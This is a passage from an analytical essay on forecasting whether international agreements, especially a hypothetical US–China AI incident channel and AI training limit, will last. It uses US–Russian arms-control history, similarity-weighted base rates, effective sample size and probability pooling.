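Some forecasters would include only agreements between superpowers in the reference class. They reason that a minor power that breaks a promise may lose its protector, but nobody can punish the United States or China without suffering unacceptable harm, so deals between the two last only while both want them. The alliance study partly supports this reasoning. If alliances between equals really are more prone to violation, including alliances between unequal partners would produce a rate that is too optimistic for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

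The resulting class is tiny and consists mostly of one relationship. Four of the seven channels in the table connect Washington with Moscow, three of those date from the Cold War, and the United States is a party to all seven. Counting just one of the successes as a failure would lower the rate from 86 to 71 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because one crisis can disrupt several channels. The Ukraine crisis stopped a US–Russian working group on arms control as well as the one on cyber security, and in August 2022 China cut off several military and civilian contacts on one day. The seven cases may therefore provide no more information than two or three independent ones.

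Adding other pairs of rivals to the reference class helps a little. India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their military operations chiefs since 1971, and used it in May 2025 to arrange a ceasefire. North Korea cut its hotlines with the South in 2016, restored them in 2018, cut them in 2020, restored them twice in 2021, and stopped answering in April 2023. Neither pair resembles two superpowers competing over AI, but the Korean hotlines show again that a rival may make a political point by refusing to answer, even though answering takes almost no effort.

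The case for using only superpower agreements is more persuasive for the training treaty than for the channel. A limit on frontier models would affect the balance of power between the two leading countries, and no agreement between smaller states has done that. A channel is closer to ordinary crisis management, which many rivals attempt. For the channel, the small class of superpower agreements is most useful for showing how agreements fail, usually through suspension during an unrelated dispute. Larger classes, such as Nyarko's American agreements, give a steadier estimate of formal survival.

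## The period an agreement belongs to: US–Russian arms control since 2000

Schmidt's count of treaty exits stops in 2010, and Nyarko's list of American agreements stops in 2012. Since then, four treaties that limited the armed forces of the United States and Russia or opened them to observation have collapsed or expired, the last in February 2026. A forecaster who relies on the older rates assumes that agreements are as likely to last now as they were then, and the US–Russian record is a good reason to doubt that.

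### How the treaties ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush wanted to build such defences, and his officials called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. According to Masters and Baumgartner's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, his stated reason was the threat from terrorists and from states such as Iran and North Korea. Bush announced the US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect after six months' notice, on 13 June 2002. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that was signed in 1993 but never entered into force.

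Two treaties then ended without dispute. START, which had cut long-range nuclear weapons since 1994, expired in December 2009. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty, a short 2002 agreement on the same weapons, in February 2011.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The treaty's members agreed on a revised version in 1999, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), Russia replied that the troops were a separate matter and also objected to NATO's expansion. After Russia left, the United States and its allies suspended their own obligations.

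The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States identified it, Russia denied having tested it at a forbidden range and said that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

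Members of the Open Skies Treaty let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and it left that November. Russia left a year later. The treaty remains in force among the other members.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. They had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, but Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, since the treaty had no provision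 for one, and stopped sending its own data. New START expired on schedule on 5 February 2026. A dataset of treaty endings would record a planned expiry, although Russia had stopped carrying out much of the treaty three years earlier.

### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

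Thomas DiNano, the US official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer suited a world with several nuclear powers. China refused to join any talks with Moscow and Washington, and Russia wanted Britain and France included, according to Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum* (2026), a Montenegrin news report. American and Russian officials discussed a wider treaty in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with the Chinese the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian digest of Reuters reporting.

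Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but contains no limits or timetable. Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

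In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result useful but badly insufficient. The United States, Russia and China have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but he thought it had achieved nothing tangible on arms control. When he wrote in December, no negotiations on a new treaty were under way in any format.

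Another hopeful sign was that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the same article reports that China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

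### Exits from other agreements

Other governments also left agreements in this period. No member had left the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, before 2025. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the military threat from Russia, and Finland soon followed. All five gave the required six months' notice, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions that same March. Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine ban during a war, so it announced a suspension, which the convention does not provide for.

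The convention had five exits within three months, but its members had by then accumulated roughly 4,000 member-years. Its exit rate over its whole life was therefore about 0.1 per cent a year, which is within Helfer's range for ordinary treaties. The same five exits can look like a collapse or like the normal rate, depending on the period a researcher chooses.

The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, five days before its second exit from the Paris Agreement. It also gave notice that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 UN climate convention. The Senate had approved that convention, but Trump still ordered the exit on his own. This supports Swaine's doubt that the treaty form makes agreements last.

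### Measuring the difference

A period effect is a change in risk that applies to agreements at a particular time, whatever their age. To look for one, a forecaster can split the record at the start of 2000 and, in each part, compare the number of endings with the number of years in which an agreement could have ended.

The calculation below covers ten agreements that restricted weapons or opened forces to observation. All took effect between Washington and Moscow, either alone or with other countries in the region. They are the ABM Treaty, the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, two treaties limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions, the INF Treaty, START, the conventional forces treaty, Open Skies, the Moscow Treaty and New START. A separate row covers five agreements on communication: the 1963 hotline, Incidents at Sea, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the 1988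 and 1989 agreements on notice of missile launches and major exercises. The five-year rates assume a constant hazard.

| What counts as an ending | 1963–1999 | 2000–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any formal ending of a weapons agreement | 1 in 74 agreement-years (93% survive five years) | 7 in 151 agreement-years (79%) |
| One side left or suspended a weapons agreement | 0 in 74 (100%) | 5 in 132 (83%) |
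| Any formal ending of a communication agreement | 0 in 98 (100%) | 0 in 135 (100%) |

The hazard for weapons agreements was 1.4 per cent a year before 2000 and 4.6 per cent afterwards, or 3.4 times as high. The counts are small, so the evidence suggests a rise but doesn't establish one. If the risk that one side would leave or suspend an agreement had been the same throughout, the chance that all five cases would fall after 2000 would be (132/206)⁵, or about 11 per cent, because 132 of the 206 agreement-years in the second row came after 2000.

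It is also weaker evidence about young agreements. All ten weapons agreements lasted at least five years, and the interim agreement expired on its fifth anniversary. None of the five that one side left or suspended was less than twelve years old at the time. The 79 per cent therefore describes treaties of mixed ages, and it may be too low for the first five years of a new one. (SALT II and START II are missing because they never took effect, so a forecast made at signing would need to be lower.)

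The communication agreements are closest to the incident channel, and none of them formally ended in either period. After suspending New START, Russia said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and the United States said it would do the same. Two newer projects did worse. Masters and Baumgartner describe a joint centre for sharing warnings of missile launches, which the two governments agreed to create in 2000. It was delayed, partly over American missile defences, and never opened. The cyber working group of 2013 did start, but was suspended within about a year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that new communication lines, which would include the incident channel, have fared worse than old ones in the recent period.

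### Three explanations

An agreement's age equals the current year minus the year it began. The INF Treaty began in 1988 and ended in 2019, aged 31, so a forecaster could attribute its end to its age, its origins or the politics of 2019. Data on that treaty alone could not separate these explanations. Statisticians call this the age–period–cohort problem. Solving it requires data on treaties of different ages in the same years, plus an assumption about at least one of the three effects.

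Governments in general may have become more willing to abandon commitments. The landmine exits, the American withdrawals, the fall in alliance reliability after 1945 and the lack of new agreements with independent verification in the 2000s all fit this explanation. If it is right, the higher hazard also applies to a new US–China agreement. However, the landmine exits and the last years of New START both reflect Russia's war in Ukraine, and one administration made all the recent American withdrawals.

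Alternatively, these treaty failures may all come from a single breakdown in US–Russian relations, counted as several. That fits Russia's suspension of New START and its final exit from the conventional forces treaty, but not the end of the ABM Treaty. The United States left that treaty less than three weeks after Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, when relations were fairly good.

Old treaties may also have ended because the rivalry they were built for had passed. The conventional forces treaty limited an alliance that no longer existed, and the ABM and INF treaties bound only two countries while others built missiles. Age is a poor explanation for the end of New START, which the two governments negotiated with modern Russia in mind. It also does not explain why the hotline and the limits on nuclear tests still exist, since they are older than most of the treaties that ended.

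The likeliest account is a mixture, with ageing behind the ABM and conventional forces cases and the broken relationship behind New START. The US–Russian record alone gives little support to a general rise in risk. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- A count of exits since 2010 from treaties that include neither Russia nor the United States, or that leaves out both countries' exits. Only a general rise in risk predicts an increase there.
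- The fate of any new US–Russian agreement. If it fails within a few years, ageing cannot be the reason. If relations improve and it lasts, the broken relationship becomes the better explanation for the earlier failures.
- The record of agreements between other pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan. A higher hazard after 2000 in several unconnected pairs would be difficult to attribute to Moscow.

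### Three ways to treat older cases

The simplest treatment is to drop everything before 2000, which gives the 79 per cent in the table but discards a third of the agreement-years. The remaining period almost exactly matches Putin's time in power, since he became acting president on 31 December 1999. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell whether the higher hazard came from the era or from Putin, who has no part in the US–China channel.

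A gentler treatment is to discount older cases gradually. Each ending and each agreement-year receives the weight

w = 0.5^(a/h)

where a is how many years ago it occurred and h is the half-life, the time it takes for evidence to lose half its weight. With a half-life of 20 years, a year of treaty experience from 2006 counts half as much as one from 2026, and a year from 1986 counts a quarter as much. Applied to all ten weapons agreements, this gives five-year survival of 80 per cent. A half-life of ten years gives 75 per cent, and no discounting at all gives 84 per cent. The data cannot show which half-life is right, so a forecaster should try several and report the range.

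The third treatment keeps every case and makes the period a variable in a model of the hazard:

λ = exp(α + βR)

R is 1 for years since 2000 and 0 for earlier years. The hazard before 2000 is exp(α), 1.4 per cent, and the multiplier for years since 2000 is exp(β), 3.4. With only eight endings, the 95 per cent interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.4 to 28, so a fall in risk remains possible. The model's advantage is that a forecaster can add other variables, such as whether Russia is a party, if the dataset includes enough other pairs of countries.

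The model also requires an explicit judgement about the future. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the next five years will resemble those since 2000, the estimate is

0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.82

All these estimates lie between 75 and 84 per cent, well below the 93 per cent from the earlier period. Ignoring the period would cause a smaller error here than relying on Cold War cases alone. These are possible estimates of the chance that a training treaty already in effect formally survives. The communication agreements remain the better guide to the channel.

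### Why treaties that fall together count for less

The ten weapons agreements did not fail independently. In 2000 Putin won parliamentary approval for START II partly by promising to abandon it if the United States left the ABM Treaty, so the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty ended both. Russia left Open Skies because the United States had left it. Similarly, Trump's memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 bodies would add 66 exits to a dataset, although it was a single decision.

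Effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted cases that would carry the same information as the cases in hand. If every pair of cases is equally correlated, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two. It is 0 if one treaty's fate reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they all stand or fall together. For ten treaties:

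| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |

Suppose eight of ten treaties survived some period. If they are independent, Wilson's method gives a plausible range of 49 to 94 per cent for the survival rate. If they have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the range widens to between 27 and 98 per cent. Adding more treaties from the same relationship barely helps, because the effective number of independent treaties can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.3, fifty US–Russian treaties would count as only 3.2 independent ones.

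Estimating ρ reliably requires comparing several groups of treaties, so it can't be done from a single relationship. A rough substitute is to count disputes instead of treaties. The departures and suspensions since 2000 come from about four disputes: missile defence in 2001, NATO's expansion in 2007, the Trump administration's complaints about Russian violations in 2018–2020, and the war in Ukraine. Four is a more realistic sample size than ten, though even these four aren't fully independent because they involve the same two governments.

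The same reasoning applies to the incident channel and the other US–China arrangements from September 2026, such as the trade truce, the planned military memorandum and the AI dialogue. One serious quarrel could end several of them. If the trade truce lapses at its January 2027 deadline, a forecaster should lower the estimated chance that the channel survives, even if neither government has mentioned AI.

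## Weighting past agreements by similarity

Forecasters who discount older treaties count past cases unequally, with age as the only difference that matters. They can do the same with every difference between a past agreement and a new one. Each past agreement gets a similarity weight, a number that sets how much it counts towards the forecast, and the forecast is the weighted share of successes:

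p = Σ sᵢxᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if past agreement i succeeded and 0 if it failed, sᵢ is its similarity weight, and Σ is the sum over all past agreements.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) introduces the formula with a physician whose patient wants to know how likely a treatment is to work. The physician has records of many earlier patients, who differ from this one in age, gender and heart condition. The formula can count them all equally, or count only exact matches by giving everyone else a weight of zero. Weights in between use all the records but count similar patients more. A forecaster of agreements can therefore give a particular hotline agreement a weight of, say, 0.6 instead of either fully including it in the reference class or excluding it.

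### Why an average

Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two conditions, which they call axioms:

- Invariance: the order of the cases on the list makes no difference. A forecaster who trusts recent cases more can still meet this condition by recording each case's date as one of its features.
- Concatenation: if a forecaster joins two lists, the new forecast lies between the forecasts from each list alone.

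Suppose one archive of agreements leads a forecaster to 80 per cent and another to 60 per cent. The joint forecast must lie between them, at a point set by the total weight in each archive. If the weights in the first add up to 4 and those in the second to 1, the joint forecast is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 5, or 76 per cent. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, defend the requirement that the joint forecast lie between the two with the example of a patient who consults doctors from different hospitals. If both doctors think an operation is more likely to succeed than fail, she has no reason to expect them to change their minds after exchanging records.

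The last two assumptions in the derivation are that an outcome that has never occurred gets a probability of zero, and that swapping the names of the outcomes swaps their probabilities but changes nothing else. The second assumption means that a case's weight can't depend on how the case turned out, so giving a treaty extra weight because it collapsed would violate it.

The proof needs at least three possible outcomes, such as "working", "lapsed" and "renounced". With three, every forecast is a point in a triangle, and the forecast for a joint list must lie on the line between the forecasts for its parts. Where two such lines cross, only one forecast is possible, and repeating the step fixes all the others. With two outcomes, every forecast lies on the same line, so there are no crossings to use. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler give the argument for yes-or-no questions, including the one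 about the incident channel, in *Empirical Similarity*.

The formula has three weaknesses that matter for agreements:

- It is unreliable for very short lists, such as one that contains only the Geneva talks on AI. Billot and colleagues intended it for lists that are long but don't contain enough exact matches.
- It doesn't detect trends. Suppose that agreements on technologies owned mostly by governments last 90 per cent of the time, those on mixed technologies 80 per cent, and those on mostly private ones 70 per cent. For an even more private technology, the trend points to about 60 per cent, but a weighted average can't fall below 70.
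- It assumes that past cases don't influence one another. Gilboa and colleagues say it works for operations but not for predicting a war in the Middle East, because each war changes the chance of the next. Arms agreements are closer to the wars, since the end of the ABM Treaty also ended START II.

### Six agreements

Suppose a forecaster has only six past agreements to help her judge whether the incident channel will last. She counts an agreement as a success if the parties were complying with it on its fifth anniversary. She weights each agreement from 0 to 1 by her own impression of how closely it resembles the channel.

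| Past agreement | Working after five years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Yes | 0.4 |
| US–Russian cyber working group, 2013 | No | 0.8 |
| New START, 2011 | Yes | 0.1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | No | 0.1 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No | 0.1 |

The successes have a total weight of 1.1 and all six cases together weigh 2.1, so the forecast is 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 52 per cent. This isn't a serious estimate of the channel's prospects, because the three successes and three failures were chosen to show the arithmetic. The example does show how the forecast changes with the weights. The forecaster gave the working group the highest weight because it also dealt with incidents on computer networks. A critic might object that a group that meets now and then is unlike a line that somebody has to answer, and halve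 its weight to 0.4. That change alone would raise the forecast to 65 per cent.

Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the list. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

If the cases are independent and have the same variance v, their weighted average has a variance of v × Σ sᵢ² / (Σ sᵢ)². An ordinary average of n cases has a variance of v ÷ n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula for n_eff. If all six weights are equal, n_eff is 6, and if one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. With the weights in the table it is 2.1² ÷ 1.19, or 3.7. Wilson's method then gives a plausible range of 16 to 87 per cent. Correlated failures, like those in the US–Russian record, would widen this range further.

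### What makes two agreements alike

A similarity weight should reflect only features that affect whether agreements work. Most of the similarities between the hotline and the incident channel are irrelevant, such as having two members and beginning with an announcement. The most important features are those that make cooperation on an issue easy or hard, which political scientists call the problem structure.

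Arild Underdal, whose team rated 14 environmental regimes, distinguishes benign problems from malign ones. A benign problem is mainly one of coordination, such as choosing the radio frequency for distress calls, where nobody gains by switching once everyone has agreed. A problem is malign when what is best for each state differs from what is best for all of them together. It becomes more malign when states want opposite things, or when the same states oppose each other on issue after issue.

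Koremenos, who criticised Nyarko's figures on American agreements, uses finer categories that she calls cooperation problems. They include the temptation to cheat, the risk that a government will later regret its promise, disagreement over how to share the gains, and uncertainty about what others are doing. A single agreement can face several of these. A limit on AI training would face all four. The incident channel mostly requires coordination, though a side that has had an embarrassing accident may be tempted not to report it.

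Five features capture much of this and are fairly easy to score, from 0 for low to 2 for high:

- Gain from cheating: how much a party benefits by secretly breaking the agreement.
- Difficulty of detection: how hard it is for the others to notice.
- Pace of technical change: how quickly the subject of the agreement changes.
- Number of capable parties: how many states could wreck the agreement on their own. Two states score 0, a few score 1 and many score 2.
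- Private ownership: how far companies, not governments, control the activity.

The last two columns of the table add up the differences from each AI agreement across all five features.

| Agreement | Gain | Detection | Pace | Parties | Private | Difference from channel | Difference from training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | | 5 |
| Training limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | |
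| Moscow–Washington hotline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Incidents at Sea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Cyber working group | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| New START | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Of the two AI agreements, the channel most resembles the cyber working group and the hotline, and the training limit most resembles the ban on biological weapons and the Iran deal. The channel is closer to the hotline, a teleprinter link set up in 1963, than to a treaty on AI, which is a good reason not to treat "AI agreements" as one class.

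Some of the scores are open to dispute. For the ban on biological weapons, a gain of 1 is a compromise between the American and Soviet records. The training limit's score for detection may also change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of AI chips over several months. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start on the three that rely on people fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical ones. If the devices worked, the score might fall from 2 to 1, which would make the training limit more similar to New START.

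To turn the differences into weights, a forecaster needs a rule for how quickly a case's weight should fall as it becomes less similar to the AI agreement. The table applies several rules to the six agreements.

| Rule | Channel | Training limit |
|---|---|---|
| All six cases count equally | 50% | 50% |
| Each point of difference cuts a case's weight by a fifth | 48% | 35% |
| Each point of difference halves a case's weight | 25% | 13% |
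| The same, counting only gain from cheating and difficulty of detection | 58% | 29% |

The channel does better than the training limit under every unequal rule, and that ranking is probably more informative than any of the percentages, which vary widely. When each point halves the weight and all five features count, the cyber working group has 73 per cent of the total weight in the channel's forecast, and the effective sample size is 1.8. The 25 per cent therefore depends mainly on that one suspended group.

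### Estimating the weights from past outcomes

Billot and colleagues' derivation doesn't specify the weights, and they regard choosing them as an empirical question. In *Empirical Similarity*, Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating them from the record itself. A simple version, which they set out in 2009, has four steps:

1. Give each feature an unknown importance, and measure the distance between two cases as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by its feature's importance.
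2. Set the similarity weight to e⁻ᵈ, where d is that distance. Identical cases get a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows.
3. Predict the outcome of each past case from all the others.
4. Choose the importances that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible.

A patient would then need a statistician to choose the method but no physician to judge which earlier patients resemble her.

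The third step is a useful check even on weights that a forecaster has chosen by hand. If each point of difference halves the weight, the other five agreements give the hotline a 56 per cent chance of success. It succeeded, so the squared error is (1 − 0.56)², or about 0.2. The squared errors for all six agreements add up to 2.39, compared with 2.16 under equal weights, so on this list weighting by the five features makes the predictions slightly worse. The largest errors are for the cyber working group and the Iran deal, which both failed despite predicted chances of success of 94 and 91 per cent.

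Adjusting the feature weights would improve the fit, but with five feature weights and six outcomes, a good fit would be very little evidence that the method forecasts well. The Alva Myrdal Centre's 128 arms control agreements would be a more promising start if researchers scored them all on the same features.

Estimating the weights also creates a theoretical problem, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. If the weights change whenever new cases arrive, the forecast from a combined list of cases may no longer lie between the forecasts from its parts, and the main justification for the formula then fails. They suggest updating the weights only at intervals but admit that this is awkward.

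### Testing the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their subjects range from scientists' attempts to keep nuclear fission secret before 1945 to the regulation of power stations.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for relying on the nuclear case. The dangers are comparable in scale, the nuclear case is the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Only the length of the record helps a forecaster much. Great danger may lead governments to negotiate, but it didn't save the ABM or INF treaties, and familiarity makes a comparison easier to explain but no more accurate.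 Fujimoto and Benz say that adding other analogies would have fragmented their argument, but a forecast can include them as extra rows in a table.

They also list three differences, taken from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large facilities, while AI is digital. And AI changes so fast that the technology may move on before a negotiation ends. These differences correspond roughly to private ownership, difficulty of detection and pace of change in the scoring above, which account for five of the seven points that separate New START from the training limit.

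Further objections in the works Hatz reviews are that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Some of the works compare advanced chips with uranium, since both are physical inputs that inspectors might count. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a trained model, once released, can spread in a way that has no nuclear parallel. The review's most direct reply is that checking compliance might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

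Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear analogy don't require the cases to be closely similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which, according to one of the studies, the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This argument is persuasive for someone designing an agreement, who can learn as much from a difference as from a similarity. It helps a forecaster much less, because each relevant difference makes a past survival rate less reliable.

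The analogy also covers very different precedents. The hotline, New START and the Iran deal all concern nuclear weapons, but they differ from the incident channel by three, six and eight points respectively. A forecaster who gave all nuclear agreements the same weight would count the Iran deal as heavily as the hotline.

### Whether structured comparison improves forecasts

Most evidence for this kind of comparison comes from business, but one experiment is fairly close to the subject of treaties. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a procedure in which experts recalled situations similar to a conflict and an administrator turned their answers into a forecast. Across decisions in eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 per cent of the forecasts were right,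 which cuts the error rate by about a fifth.

The procedure did best among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, with 60 per cent of their forecasts correct. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the procedure, because people who know a field that well might have forecast better with any method. Eight conflicts are also a small sample for a general claim, and conflicts usually resolve much sooner than a five-year question about an agreement.

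Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the idea on business decisions. In a study of private-equity investments (stakes in companies that aren't traded on a stock exchange), a reference class of comparable deals performed better than a few analogies the decision makers already knew. In a study of film revenues, similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgements of similarity, produced better forecasts than regression models.

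McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what is probably the same private-equity exercise. The investors first traced the path of a current investment step by step and expected a return of about 50 per cent. They then compared it in a table with similar investments, and found that their estimate was more than double the return on those most like it. This is good evidence that the investors were more optimistic than the record justified, but weaker evidence that the record accurately predicted this deal's return, because the investment was still under way.

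The film study is the stronger test of similarity weights, but films resemble one another far more than arms treaties do, and each produces a revenue figure within months. The same article mentions an example closer to international politics. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, compiled 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts in little more than 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq. So compiling a few dozen cases is feasible, though at that speed he probably didn't score each one in much depth.

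### How bias can return through the weights

Similarity weights can bring back the bias that base rates were meant to remove. An optimist about the incident channel might give the hotline a weight of 0.9, Incidents at Sea 0.8 and the cyber working group 0.2. A pessimist might give them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. If both give the other three agreements 0.1, the optimist's forecast is 82 per cent and the pessimist's is 35 per cent, although both use the same six cases and outcomes.

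Gilboa and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had merely replaced the question "which probability?" with "which similarity?". They call this a step forward because data can help answer the question about similarity. Forecasters of AI agreements don't yet have enough data for that. Until they do, three precautions help.

The first is blind scoring. Someone who won't do the scoring writes a short description of each agreement, leaving out its name and outcome, and the raters score only the description. Hindsight affects the feature scores as well as the overall impression. A rater who knows that the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban is likely to score the gain from cheating as 2, and the outcome then affects the weight, which violates the formula's assumptions. Blinding works best for obscure agreements, since any expert would recognise the Moscow hotline from one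 sentence.

Using several raters reduces the effect of any one person's preferences. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes similarity-based forecasting as a process in which several people rate how closely past decisions resemble the present one, and a simple statistical procedure combines their ratings. If the optimist and the pessimist averaged their weights, the forecast would be 62 per cent.

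The raters should probably work separately. Green and Armstrong found that collaboration didn't help, and a confident colleague may pull the others towards a mistaken view. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study of forecasts about conflicts, in which 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41 per cent. The gap could be chance with so few forecasts, but it doesn't support giving confident raters more weight.

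Fixing the features in advance serves the same purpose as choosing classes in advance, and forecasters should also fix the rule that turns differences into weights. Halving a weight instead of cutting it by a fifth lowered the channel's forecast from 48 to 25 per cent, although the scores stayed the same. Forecasters may still discover that they left out a feature, such as whether the two leaders get on. They can add it without reopening the argument over which features to use if they score every past agreement on it, including those that would weaken their case, and publish the forecast both with and without it.

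## Averaging and pooling rates that disagree

Similarity weights turn a list of past agreements into one rate, but forecasters often have only the rates that different researchers calculated for different classes. Suppose the five-year survival rates for four classes are 95, 80, 50 and 25 per cent (illustrative figures). Each way of combining them into one probability assumes something different about how the classes relate to the agreement being forecast, so choosing a method is partly a judgement about that agreement.

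### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the rate from class i and wᵢ is that class's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. With equal weights, the four rates give 62.5 per cent.

The logarithmic pool takes the average on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

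ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

| Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Average | | 0.81 |

Log-odds of 0.81 correspond to odds of 2.24, or a probability of 69 per cent. This is higher than the linear pool because 95 per cent is much further from even odds, measured in log-odds, than 25 per cent is.

The two pools differ most when one rate is extreme. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool of 0.1 per cent and 50 per cent is about 3 per cent, while the linear pool is 25 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as taking experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability.

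A logarithmic pool's sensitivity to extreme rates can be a serious fault when the extreme rate comes from a tiny class. The Geneva talks on AI, counted as a class of one, have a survival rate of zero, and a logarithmic pool that includes a zero is zero whatever the other classes' rates. One remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Geneva rate then becomes 1 ÷ 3, or 33 per cent.

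### What each pool assumes

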